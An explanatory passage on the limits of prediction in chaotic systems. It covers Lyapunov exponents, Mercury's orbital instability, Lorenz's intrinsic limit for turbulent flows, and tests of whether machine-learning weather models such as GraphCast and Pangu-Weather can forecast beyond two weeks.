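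Even when a planet's position can no longer be predicted, its orbit may change only mildly. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau computed 2,501 possible futures of the Solar System, each five billion years long, from slightly different starting states that all fitted what astronomers know. In 99 per cent of the runs the orbits went on changing mildly, as they do now. In the other 1 per cent Mercury's orbit became very elongated, in many cases until the planet hit Venus or the Sun. In one run the disturbance spread to all the inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. They followed 201 variants of that run. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, and Venus hit the Earth in 18.

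*Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) puts the half-life of Mercury's orbit at 30 to 40 billion years, nearly ten thousand times its Lyapunov time. The Lyapunov exponent can therefore be used to estimate when a forecast of the planets' positions will fail, but it is almost no help in estimating when a planet might be lost. The risk of loss also changes over time, which the half-life does not show. At a constant risk, a half-life of 40 billion years would mean a chance of loss of about 8 per cent in the first five billion. The computed chance is only about 1 per cent, because Mercury's orbit must first move far from its present shape.

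Researchers have reached this 1 per cent by several methods. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022) compared sets of runs with different time steps and somewhat different physics, and found no statistically significant difference in the odds. Tiny differences in the starting state also have little effect on the odds, but leaving out an important force can change them a lot. General relativity makes Mercury's elongated orbit turn slightly faster, which keeps its turning out of step with that of Jupiter's orbit. When Laskar left out this effect, the chance of a collision within five billion years rose to 60 per cent. Kaib (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added the pull of stars that pass near the Sun, which most earlier work had ignored. This raised Mercury's odds of instability by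 50 to 80 per cent and gave the Earth about a 0.2 per cent chance of a collision or ejection.

### How fast information runs out

One can also measure error growth by counting the digits a forecaster loses. In the doubling map the loss is one binary digit, or *bit*, per step. In the pinball game it is at least 2.3 bits per bounce, since the error grows at least fivefold and five is about 2^2.3. In Lorenz's equations it is about one bit per circuit, and for the inner planets about one bit every three million years.

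These figures count the loss in the one direction in which errors grow fastest, but a system with many variables can have many directions in which errors grow. Suppose a hundred doubling maps run side by side from separate starting numbers. A forecaster who knows 30 binary digits of each number can still see 29 steps ahead, as with a single map, but now loses 100 bits at every step. The total rate of loss is the *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy*, which Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai defined in the late 1950s. It is also the rate at which a forecaster needs new information to keep up. For a large class of systems, it equals the sum of all the positive Lyapunov exponents, though the largest one sets the horizon.

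Suppose an observer watches the system and sends corrections to a colleague who runs a copy of it. For the hundred maps, the observer must send at least 100 bits per step on average to keep the copy accurate, however the corrections are encoded. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* describes a version of the entropy as the bandwidth needed to reproduce a system's path to a given accuracy. Weather services face the same problem, so they feed new observations into their models several times a day.

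The same error growth that limits forecasts lets later observations reveal the starting state more precisely. Someone who records at each step whether the number in a doubling map lies in the lower or the upper half learns one more binary digit of the starting number. After 1,000 steps, this observer knows the starting number to 1,000 binary digits, far more than any instrument could have measured at the time. The observer can then reconstruct the past very precisely, but the future is as uncertain as before because the next digits are still unknown.

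### Where the formula misleads

The exponent is a long-run average, but a forecast covers only one stretch of one path. One variant of the doubling map multiplies a number by four if it is below one quarter, and otherwise subtracts one quarter and multiplies by four thirds. A number picked at random falls below one quarter a quarter of the time, so the long-run geometric average growth is a factor of about 1.75 per step, or 280 over ten steps. But about 6 per cent of starting numbers stay above one quarter for all ten steps, and for them a small error grows only 18-fold. Another 2 per cent fall below one quarter at least six times, and their errors grow more than 12,000-fold. The average growth rate over a limited stretch is the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*. A forecaster can calculate it from the estimated starting state to learn beforehand whether to trust a particular forecast.

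In Lorenz's equations, the growth rate of a small error also depends on the starting state. In his published run, the fluid spent about 15 units of time in slowly widening swings around one steady circulation before it began to reverse irregularly. Near that steady circulation, small errors grow at a rate of about 0.09, a tenth of the average, so a forecast that starts there lasts far longer than one would expect from the average rate. As Valadão and colleagues point out, an error may even shrink for a while before it starts to grow.

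How fast an error grows also depends on its size. In a system like Lorenz's, with one characteristic scale, a small error grows exponentially until it is a sizeable fraction of the system's whole range, then levels off. Turbulent air has whirls of every size, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. Since the Lyapunov exponent describes vanishingly small errors, it reflects only the smallest and fastest whirls. For a wind of 10 metres per second and whirls up to a kilometre across, the estimates that Valadão and colleagues use give a Lyapunov time of about three thousandths of a second. An error of one centimetre per second in a wind measurement can grow at that rate only until it reaches about six centimetres per second, the typical speed of the smallest whirls. Beyond that, it can grow only at the slower pace of larger whirls, so it takes longer to reach a metre per second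 than the roughly 15 thousandths of a second that the Lyapunov time would imply.

The *finite-size Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast an error of a given size grows. Researchers measure the average time the error takes to grow by a fixed factor, such as two, and divide the logarithm of the factor by that time. For very small errors the result is the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. For larger errors in turbulence, Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues found in *Predictability in the large* that the exponent falls as the inverse square of the error, so an error twice as large takes four times as long to double again. Most of the time before a forecast stops being useful is then taken up by the last few doublings, when the error is already large, so removing the smallest errors at the start gains very little time. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that, for this reason, some fluids cannot be predicted beyond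 a certain time, however much measurements improve.

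## Is there a horizon that no better measurement could extend?

In ordinary chaos, a more precise measurement always lengthens the forecast a little. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, however, Lorenz (1969) proposed that in some fluids, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two random states within a fixed time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Although such a fluid obeys deterministic laws, no observer could distinguish it from one governed partly by chance.

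A forecaster can therefore face two limits. The *practical limit* is the horizon that forecasters reach with present data and models, and better instruments and computers can extend it. The *intrinsic limit* is the horizon that no reduction of the initial error could extend, short of removing the error completely. The doubling map has a practical limit but no intrinsic one. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) explain in *Atmospheric predictability* that Lorenz divided fluids into those with an intrinsic limit and those without one.

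The famous butterfly belongs to the stronger claim, that there is a horizon no better measurement could extend. In 1972 Lorenz gave a talk on whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), the session's convener, Philip Merilees, supplied the butterfly title while Lorenz was abroad, and Lorenz's own image had been a sea gull. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, notes that the talk drew on Lorenz's 1969 paper. His 1963 equations can't be used to answer the question in the title, because they don't describe how small and large whirls affect each other.

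### Why the extra time runs out

Suppose a forecaster knows everything about the large whirls in a turbulent flow and nothing about those below a certain size. The unknown whirls disturb whirls twice their size, which then disturb whirls twice as large again. Each step takes about one *turnover time*, which is a whirl's size divided by its speed. Valadão and colleagues credit the simplest version of this argument to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly.

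1. Large whirls break up into smaller ones and pass their energy down. A whirl of size ℓ and speed *u* has an energy per kilogram proportional to *u*², and passes it on in about one turnover time, ℓ/*u*. Energy therefore flows down at a rate of about *u*³/ℓ.
2. In a steady flow this rate is the same at every size, so *u* is proportional to ℓ^(1/3).
3. The turnover time ℓ/*u* is then proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies it by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.
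4. If T is the turnover time of the largest whirls, an error that starts in infinitely small whirls reaches the largest after about T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7 T.

The error has to climb through infinitely many sizes, but it passes the small ones so quickly that the total time is finite.

In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) work through the example of air near the ground, with whirls up to a kilometre across and a typical speed of 3.4 metres per second. The largest whirls therefore turn over in just under five minutes.

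| Largest whirls unknown to the forecaster | Their turnover time | Time until the error spoils the 1 km whirls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4.9 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| 500 m | 3.1 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| 125 m | 73 seconds | 11.1 minutes |
| 1 m | 2.9 seconds | 13.1 minutes |
| 1 mm | 0.03 seconds | 13.2 minutes |

A forecaster who already knows every whirl larger than a metre can predict five seconds further ahead by learning every whirl larger than a millimetre. In the doubling map, the same thousandfold improvement always adds ten steps. Beyond the horizon, according to *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, nobody could compute even which way a large whirl turns. Lorenz's 1969 calculation gave a horizon of a little over two weeks for the whole atmosphere, whose largest whirls are far bigger and slower.

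The factor of 0.63 depends on the flow's *energy spectrum*, which describes how its energy is divided among whirls of different sizes. In many flows the energy at wavenumber *k* is proportional to *k*^(−p), where a larger *k* means smaller whirls. The turnover time is then proportional to *k*^((p−3)/2). For p = 5/3, halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 0.63. For p = 7/3 the factor is 0.79, and the series adds up to 4.8 turnover times. For p = 3 the factor is 1, so the series has no finite sum and the horizon has no fixed limit. Each thousandfold reduction in the size of the unknown whirls then adds another ten turnover times to the horizon, much as in ordinary chaos.

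The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. *Atmospheric Predictability* (Durran and Gingrich, 2014) cites aircraft measurements in which p is about 5/3 at wavelengths below roughly 400 kilometres and gradually approaches 3 above that. The limit remains despite the steeper range, because there are fewer than five doublings between 400 and 10,000 kilometres, which add only a few terms to the sum. The endless series of smaller whirls still follows the 5/3 rule.

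### How firm is Lorenz's calculation?

Lorenz calculated how long each step takes instead of assuming that it takes one turnover time. He derived equations for how the error grows in each band of sizes, introduced a small error near the smallest sizes, and recorded when the error in each band reached its maximum. For p = 5/3 and p = 7/3, the intervals between these times shrank by the factors given above. He did not run the case p = 3, but extrapolated to it from the other two.

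The main objection to his model is that it combines a spectrum of p = 5/3 with equations for a two-dimensional fluid, which naturally produces p = 3. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, corrected this by using equations that do produce 5/3. The error grew in much the same way, and they concluded that the spectrum matters far more than the choice of equations.

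The borderline case, p = 3, is less certain. When Leung and colleagues ran Lorenz's model with this value, the intervals still shrank slightly. Each halving multiplied them by about 0.97, which would give a finite sum of about 29 turnover times. They then simulated the full two-dimensional equations in five pairs of runs, each pair differing only in a small initial disturbance, and found a factor of about 0.85, which would give a sum of between six and seven turnover times. Both results contradict Lorenz's extrapolation, and Leung and colleagues did not explain the disagreement. By contrast, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues, from two-dimensional equations without viscosity, that interactions among a great many whirls can make the largest motions more predictable. The size of the limit for the largest weather systems is therefore less certain than the cascade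 at smaller scales.

### What mathematicians have proved

In real air the series cannot continue forever, because viscosity smooths out whirls smaller than about half a millimetre. An error too small to disturb even the smallest whirls grows by ordinary chaos, with a Lyapunov time of about 0.02 seconds for the air in the table. Each tenfold cut in such an error adds about 0.045 seconds to the forecast, so gaining one more minute would require dividing the error by about 10¹³⁴⁶. The equations for a viscous fluid may therefore have no intrinsic limit on prediction, but nobody could ever reduce the error enough to benefit.

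The Navier–Stokes equations are the standard law of motion for a fluid with viscosity. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that in two dimensions they are *well-posed*, which means that every starting state leads to exactly one future, and that future depends continuously on the starting state. Forecasters could therefore predict a two-dimensional fluid as far ahead as they liked, whatever the spectrum, if they could make the initial error small enough.

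Leung and colleagues reconciled the theorem with Lorenz's limit. The proof guarantees that the later error is at most the initial error times some factor. If p is less than 3, this factor grows exponentially as the calculation includes finer whirls, and stops growing only at the sizes where viscosity takes over. To offset this growth, a forecaster would have to shrink the initial error exponentially, but confining the error to ever smaller whirls shrinks it much more slowly. The smallest whirls that weather models resolve are at least seven or eight powers of ten larger than the viscous sizes. Although a two-dimensional fluid provably has no intrinsic limit, any forecaster who cannot resolve its smallest whirls will still face one.

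Nobody had proved the corresponding theorem in three dimensions when Palmer wrote in 2024. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (August 2026) still treats that problem as open, but notes that the conceivable ways for the equations to break down look increasingly special and remote from real fluids. Palmer, Andreas Döring and Gregory Seregin argued in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that the answer makes no practical difference to forecasters. The two-dimensional case supports them, because well-posedness has been proved there and the proof doesn't help forecasters.

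Gregory Eyink, a co-author of Bandak's, agrees that the effect matters but thinks the 2014 paper looked for its origin in the wrong equations. In *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024), he objects to tracing it to the possibility that the viscous equations have several solutions. Simulations of a thin shear layer in a two-dimensional fluid show the same unpredictability, even though the viscous equations have only one solution in that case. He instead traces the unpredictability to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity.

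### One starting state, many futures

The Euler equations can have many solutions for the same starting state, like the equations for Norton's dome. Two specks of dust in idealised turbulence illustrate how this can happen. The difference in wind between two points grows as the cube root of the distance *r* between them, so the specks separate at a speed proportional to *r*^(1/3). If they start at exactly the same point, they stay together forever in one solution, while in another they drift apart at once and *r*² grows as the cube of time. With the figures for air near the ground, they are roughly 50 metres apart after a minute. Starting them a millimetre apart adds about five centimetres to that distance.

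Real air has a little viscosity, which makes the specks' paths unique, and a little random molecular motion, which disturbs them. As both become negligible, the specks stay together if the molecular noise vanishes much faster than the viscosity, but if it vanishes more slowly, their separation remains random however weak the noise becomes. Researchers call this persistent randomness *spontaneous stochasticity*, and it can affect the whole flow as well as the specks in it.

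Bandak and colleagues tested whether thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules, is enough to set it off. A flow's Reynolds number, its size times its speed divided by its viscosity, indicates how turbulent the flow is. This number is about 230 million for air near the ground, but full simulations with thermal noise reach only about 500. The team therefore used a *shell model*, which represents the motion at each size with a single complex number and lets each size interact only with its near neighbours. Their model had 40 sizes, each half the one before.

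They ran it many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the random kicks that represented thermal noise. As they raised the Reynolds number from about 6 million to 100 million, the speeds at one chosen size settled into a fixed, broad distribution. A different rule for how the noise varies with size gave the same distribution. The direct effect of the noise at that size was 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the spread in the speeds, so the error must have spread up from smaller whirls. When they switched the noise off, each Reynolds number gave a single speed, and these speeds did not converge as the Reynolds number rose.

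For whirls larger than about ten centimetres, the time they took to become random no longer depended on the strength of the noise. It was about 3.4 turnover times, close to the 2.7 of the simple series. For a whirl one kilometre across, that is about 17 minutes. The distribution can be predicted, so a forecast can still give probabilities when it can't give the path.

This is good evidence that Lorenz's mechanism can work with no disturbance larger than molecular motion, but it comes from a shell model, which has no positions in space and therefore no fronts, clouds or mountains. The team also chose starting states that were already rough at every size, because otherwise they would have had to wait for small whirls to form. They say the result still needs checking beyond the shell model.

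### The floor under the initial error

Thermal noise limits how far better measurement can extend a forecast, which viscosity alone does not. A forecaster who treats air as a fluid cannot reduce the initial error below the random motion of its molecules, and new random motion keeps disturbing the forecast after it starts. By the team's formula, thermal noise disturbs the smallest whirls in the air described in the table within about a sixth of a second. The error then grows as before.

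Thermal noise also affects what a literal butterfly could do. Valadão and colleagues added a very small disturbance to a shell model, at a scale smaller than the smallest whirls. Without thermal noise, viscosity first shrank the disturbance, in some cases by several powers of ten, before it grew exponentially. With thermal noise, the disturbance shrank only until it was lost in the noise, and two copies of the flow then drifted apart as fast as they would have without the disturbance.

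On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, even tracking every molecule, as Laplace's demon does, would remove the limit set by thermal noise only briefly. Some uncertainty about the molecules' paths would be unavoidable, and it would grow very fast because each molecule in air collides several billion times a second.

Even a perfect thermometer of this kind could gain little, as a rough calculation shows. A cube of air half a millimetre wide has a random thermal speed of about five millionths of a metre per second. If we treat the cube as a single object, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows its speed to be definite to about 10⁻²¹ metres per second or a little better, which is some 10¹⁶ times smaller than the thermal speed. Since the error grows tenfold every 0.045 seconds, starting from the quantum limit instead of the thermal one would lengthen the forecast by less than a second.

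### Do butterflies matter to forecasters?

Durran and Gingrich accept the cascade but argue that forecasters have much larger errors to worry about. They point to an experiment in Lorenz's 1969 paper that later researchers largely overlooked. Lorenz moved the initial error from the smallest whirls to the largest, kept its absolute size the same, and found that the forecast failed just as quickly. Errors spread down to small whirls even faster than they spread up, so a slight error in the large whirls soon ruins the forecast of the small ones, and the errors then spread back up as usual.

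The damage to a forecast therefore depends on the absolute energy of the error, and large whirls contain far more energy than small ones. With a 5/3 spectrum, knowing nothing about motions 10 kilometres across does as much damage as a 0.2 per cent error in the energy at 400 kilometres. Durran and Gingrich apply this percentage directly to wind speeds, but energy depends on the square of speed, so the equivalent error in the wind is nearer 5 per cent. Their conclusion still holds after this correction. Even if butterflies all over the world flapped in step and made the motion at 10 centimetres completely unknown, the damage would equal that of an error of about three parts in a million in the wind at 400 kilometres. They concede that this example is well outside the range where their model is valid.

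They also tried a more realistic case, with initial errors like those in forecasts of two winter storms on the American East Coast in 2010. Removing all the initial errors at wavelengths below 400 kilometres made almost no difference from the sixth hour on. When they instead removed the errors at wavelengths above 400 kilometres, the error at a wavelength of about 100 kilometres took roughly three times as long to reach the same level. Their model leaves out the processes that drive cyclones and thunderstorms, but errors grew in it much as they did in a detailed weather model run 100 times for each storm.

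This objection concerns the practical limit. Lorenz's intrinsic limit would remain even if forecasters knew the large-scale winds almost perfectly. The smallest whirls would determine how far ahead they could forecast only once they had that knowledge. Until then, measuring the large-scale winds better improves forecasts more than measuring the small whirls does.

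## How far ahead can weather be forecast, and has machine learning moved the limit?

The weather offers as good a comparison of the practical and intrinsic limits of prediction as any chaotic system, because forecasters predict it every day and check every forecast. Meteorologists usually put the intrinsic limit at about two weeks, and many credit the figure to Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that small errors doubled every five days in one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

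With a fixed doubling time of five days, each halving of the initial error would add five days to the forecast, so a fixed doubling time does not imply an intrinsic limit. The idea of an intrinsic limit came from Lorenz's 1969 calculation, which happened to give a similar figure. But his model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed large storms, and he later accepted that this made it a poor guide to the real atmosphere's limit. Better estimates came only later, from detailed weather models.

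### Twin experiments

In a *twin experiment*, researchers run one weather model twice from almost the same starting state and record how long the two runs take to become as different as two states picked at random from the same season. The model also stands in for the real atmosphere, so its faults do not count as errors.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), used the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with grid points about 9 kilometres apart. For each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran ten 20-day simulations from starting states that differed by as much as the centre's real uncertainty about the weather. They then repeated the simulations with differences a tenth as large.

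In the middle latitudes, the runs with realistic errors became as different as they could get after 10 to 12 days. With errors a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. The energy of the smaller errors grew a hundredfold in the first three or four days, reaching the level at which the realistic errors had started. It then took another 10 to 12 days to grow nearly a hundredfold again. Small errors therefore grew much faster than large ones, as Lorenz's cascade from small whirls to large ones requires.

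Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth with an equation adapted from Lorenz:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a fraction of its maximum, *a* is the rate at which errors grow in large weather systems, and *b* is the rate at which small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding error. When ε is tiny, *aε* is negligible and the error grows at the steady rate *b*, however small it was at the start. A forecast that starts with no error soon behaves as if it had started with an error of *b*/*a*. When the team put a starting error of one ten-billionth into the fitted equation, the forecast lasted at most hours longer than with the tenth-sized errors. This is an extrapolation, since they ran no experiment with errors that small.

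The limit depends on the size of the weather system. In these runs, forecasts lost all skill within three days for features smaller than 200 kilometres, five days for those smaller than 400 kilometres, and ten days for those smaller than 1,000 kilometres. The two-week estimate therefore applies to the largest weather systems, and the limit for a thunderstorm is much shorter.

Because both twins come from the same model, the experiment measures how errors grow in that model. Zhang and colleagues also ran one pair of ten-day forecasts with an American model whose grid points were three kilometres apart, and the errors grew in much the same way. Twin experiments by Falko Judt and Tobias Selz, which Vonich and Hakim cite, gave slightly longer limits of 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Žagar and Szunyogh objected that Zhang's team had neglected model error. Sun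 (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that this concern does not apply to an intrinsic limit, which is correct because an intrinsic limit assumes a perfect model by definition. But the accuracy of the estimate in days still depends on how closely error growth in the model matches error growth in the real atmosphere.

### How far forecasts reach now

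Meteorologists score a forecast by comparing its departures from the seasonal average with those that occurred. This score, the *anomaly correlation*, is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. By convention, a forecast is useful while its score for air pressure patterns at a height of about five kilometres stays above 0.6. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European centre's forecasts were useful for about ten days in 2019, up from seven days thirty years earlier. They estimated that halving the error in the starting state would add about two days, and cutting it to a tenth would add up to five.

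Machine learning has since given forecasters neural networks that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They are trained on about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Each network predicts the weather some hours ahead, and forecasters feed its output back in to go further. These networks need far less computing power than physical models and are often more accurate, but they have not moved the ten-day mark by much. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues tested Huawei's network, Pangu-Weather, and found that its forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days. Beyond two weeks, according to *S2S-JEPA* (2026), networks that predict the whole weather map drift towards smooth maps that are little better than *climatology*, the long-run record of usual weather.

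### A hindcast of 33 days

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. They worked with *hindcasts*, which are forecasts made after the event, and looked for starting states from which GraphCast would reproduce what had happened. Their method relies on tracing the network's errors back through every step of the calculation.

1. They started GraphCast from the reanalysis for a given date and ran it for two days.
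2. They compared its output with the reanalysis at every six-hour step and added up the errors.
3. They calculated how a slight change in each number of the starting state would alter the total error, and adjusted all the numbers to reduce it.
4. After up to 100 such rounds they lengthened the run by three days and began again from the adjusted state.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and tuned each starting state to the following 14 days of weather. Ten days into the forecast, the tuned states cut the average squared error by 86 per cent. The smallest improvement was 77 per cent. For 61 of the dates, they calculated with more decimal places and tuned the states to 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation of these hindcasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained significantly better than that of untuned forecasts for 33 days.

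The changes to the starting states were about as large as the errors that meteorologists expect in a reanalysis. The hindcasts also kept roughly the right amount of variation, so they did not score well merely by being smooth. Vonich and Hakim concluded that starting states exist from which skilful forecasts run far beyond two weeks, but they did not claim that anyone could find such a state in time to use it.

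### Did the tuning find the true starting state?

The 33-day hindcasts started from states that contained information about 32 of those days. Hindcasts from states tuned to only the first 14 days are a fairer test, because later weather played no part in the tuning. Their errors grew at about the normal rate from day 14, and by about day 30 they were no better than hindcasts from untuned states. Their advantage therefore lasted about 16 days beyond the tuning period, close to the usual limit.

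A second difficulty is that a wrong starting value can make up for a fault in the model, as the doubling map illustrates. Suppose the true system doubles a number, adds 0.01 and drops the whole-number part, while the forecaster's model leaves out the 0.01. If both start from the true value, 0.137, the model is wrong by 0.31 after five steps. If the model starts from 0.147 instead, it is wrong by 0.01 at the start and still wrong by only 0.01 after 20 steps.

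The additions could even vary at random between 0 and 0.01. Nobody could then predict the true number for more than about eight steps. But once the additions had happened, someone could calculate a starting value from which plain doubling would stay within 0.01 of the whole recorded path. So a long hindcast can exist even for a system that nobody could forecast for long. GraphCast is far more complicated than the doubling map, and nothing guarantees that an imperfect weather model has a path that stays close to the real weather for a month. The hindcasts show that GraphCast does have such paths, which is good evidence of its accuracy, but not that a forecaster would have found them by measuring the air more precisely.

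Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned states to Pangu-Weather to test whether the tuning corrects the reanalysis or compensates for GraphCast's faults. If the tuned states were closer to the truth, both networks should have benefited about equally. Four days into the forecast, the tuning had cut GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather can use only one of them and does not take in vertical winds or rainfall. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the tuned states mix real corrections with compensation for GraphCast's errors.

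At least some of the corrections may fix real errors in the reanalysis. On average, the tuning strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in the reanalysis. But when Vonich and Hakim added only this average correction to the starting states, the forecast error fell by just 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which are much harder to check.

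In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and tuned GraphCast itself, making a small set of corrections to its internal numbers for each forecast. The errors fell by about as much as before. When they tuned both together, the improvement was similar however they divided the correction between the starting state and the model. A better hindcast is therefore not enough on its own to tell which of the two was wrong.

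They then used Pangu-Weather to check each change to the starting state. The procedure accepted a change only if it improved both networks' forecasts, and otherwise it could adjust only GraphCast itself. The gap between the two networks' average improvement shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent, while GraphCast's forecasts, with both sets of corrections, improved about as much as before. This suggests that much of the earlier adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's faults. The check isn't fully independent, because both networks were trained on the same reanalysis and may share its errors. It also uses weather that a real forecaster would not have seen yet.

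### Networks without the butterfly effect

Using GraphCast to study the limit of weather prediction also assumes that small errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that this was not true of Pangu-Weather. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they extended the test to six machine-learning models, including GraphCast, and compared these with ICON, a physical model of the German Weather Service. They started every model from the weather of 26 June 2021, with initial differences a thousandth as large as the real uncertainty.

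Researchers looked for six features of the butterfly effect. Tiny errors should grow very fast at first, grow where it rains, and follow a different pattern from the large errors in everyday forecasts. They should also start at the smallest scales, spread through air flowing out of storms, and impose an intrinsic limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. In the most detailed version of the ICON weather model, with grid points 2.5 kilometres apart, the energy of the error grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The coarser versions behaved in broadly the same way.

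Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger network from Microsoft, showed none of the six features. Their errors grew at the same slow rate however small they were at the start, so each further reduction of the initial error lengthened the forecast, as in the doubling map. GraphCast and three other models showed fast early error growth and some sign of a limit, but these errors came from the computer's rounding of numbers. They appeared evenly over the globe, with no relation to rain. When Selz and Craig moved two of these models from graphics processors, which rounded more coarsely, to ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. GraphCast's errors shrank to about a fifth of their size.

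By Selz and Craig's measure, ICON's forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. GraphCast's levelled off at about 15 days on a graphics processor and 17 on an ordinary one. Because GraphCast's limit depends on the processor, it can't be a property of the atmosphere. This limit probably didn't restrict Vonich and Hakim's longest hindcasts, because their calculations used more decimal places and so had far less rounding error.

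Selz and Craig blame the training data. The errors in a reanalysis are about a thousand times as large as the differences between the starting states in their experiment. These errors hide such small differences, so a network can't learn their effects from the data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the training data, but for leaving out small and fast motions. They tested this with a simple system that Lorenz devised in the 1990s, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different parts of its record. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on the full record reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. The first kind of network had in effect learned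 a less unstable system, in which errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Small errors grew almost as fast in the one-hour version as in ICON, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Missing fast motions may not fully explain this difference, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds some error. Errors in the one-hour version also did not always grow fastest where it rained, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this version has the real butterfly effect.

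They also trained a network on the reanalysis in reverse, to work out yesterday's weather from today's. Its results were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching network that ran forwards. Physical equations can't be run backwards like this, because friction and mixing, like the spread of heat in Maxwell's essay, are unstable when calculated in reverse. The network avoids this instability because its data contain little of the small-scale motion in which the errors would grow fastest.

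These networks each give a single forecast, but newer ones use random numbers to produce a range of possible forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them with 50 forecasts each, again from 26 June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues report that the models poorly reproduce the fast early growth at small scales. Their evidence is weaker than Selz and Craig's, because three of the four models started with differences already as large as they could get at a scale of 400 kilometres. Only NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations, started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as expected.

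### Can such a model reveal the atmosphere's own limit?

Forecasters can still learn about the practical limit from these networks. In Selz and Craig's experiment, errors grew at similar rates in all the models from the second day on, whether or not a model reproduced the butterfly effect. Today's forecasts begin with errors large enough for this slower growth to dominate from the start. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect will dominate only once initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, a network can help forecasters identify the measurements that would most improve their forecasts.

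Vonich and Hakim draw the stronger conclusion that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably at least as predictable as they were in the hindcasts, and that fast-growing small errors may affect these patterns only weakly. In their view, a network that lacks such errors may not be defective. But the version of GraphCast they used has grid points about 110 kilometres apart at the equator and doesn't represent individual thunderstorms, so it can't show how much a thunderstorm disturbs the large-scale flow. Inferring the atmosphere's properties from such a model can also be misleading. From the backward-running network, for example, one would wrongly conclude that mixing and friction can largely be undone.

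*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) proposes as a compromise that two weeks is the limit for predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, while some slow, planet-wide patterns remain predictable for longer. That may well be true, but its evidence is Vonich and Hakim's tuned hindcasts, so the doubts about those hindcasts apply here too. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) are more careful in their review, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. They say that predictability beyond two weeks can arise within machine-learning models when researchers optimise the starting state, but that this tuning does not remove the limits set by chaos.

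The physical models give much better support for a limit of roughly two weeks, because their errors grow through processes that meteorologists can identify in real storms. But nobody has measured the limit directly. ICON's most detailed version needed too much computing power to run for long enough, so Selz and Craig's figure of 12 to 13 days comes from coarser versions that only approximate the effects of thunderstorms. Vonich and Hakim suggest trying their tuned starting states in physical models. A harder test would be to tune the states using only weather up to the day of the forecast and see whether the forecasts still have skill a month later.

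## What does averaging many forecasts recover?

Forecasters average at two stages. Before a forecast, they can average repeated measurements of the present to get a better starting state, which lets them follow the true path for longer. Afterwards, they can average many forecasts made from slightly different starting states. This average has a smaller error than a single forecast, mainly because it leaves out the details that nobody can predict.

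### A hundred measurements instead of one

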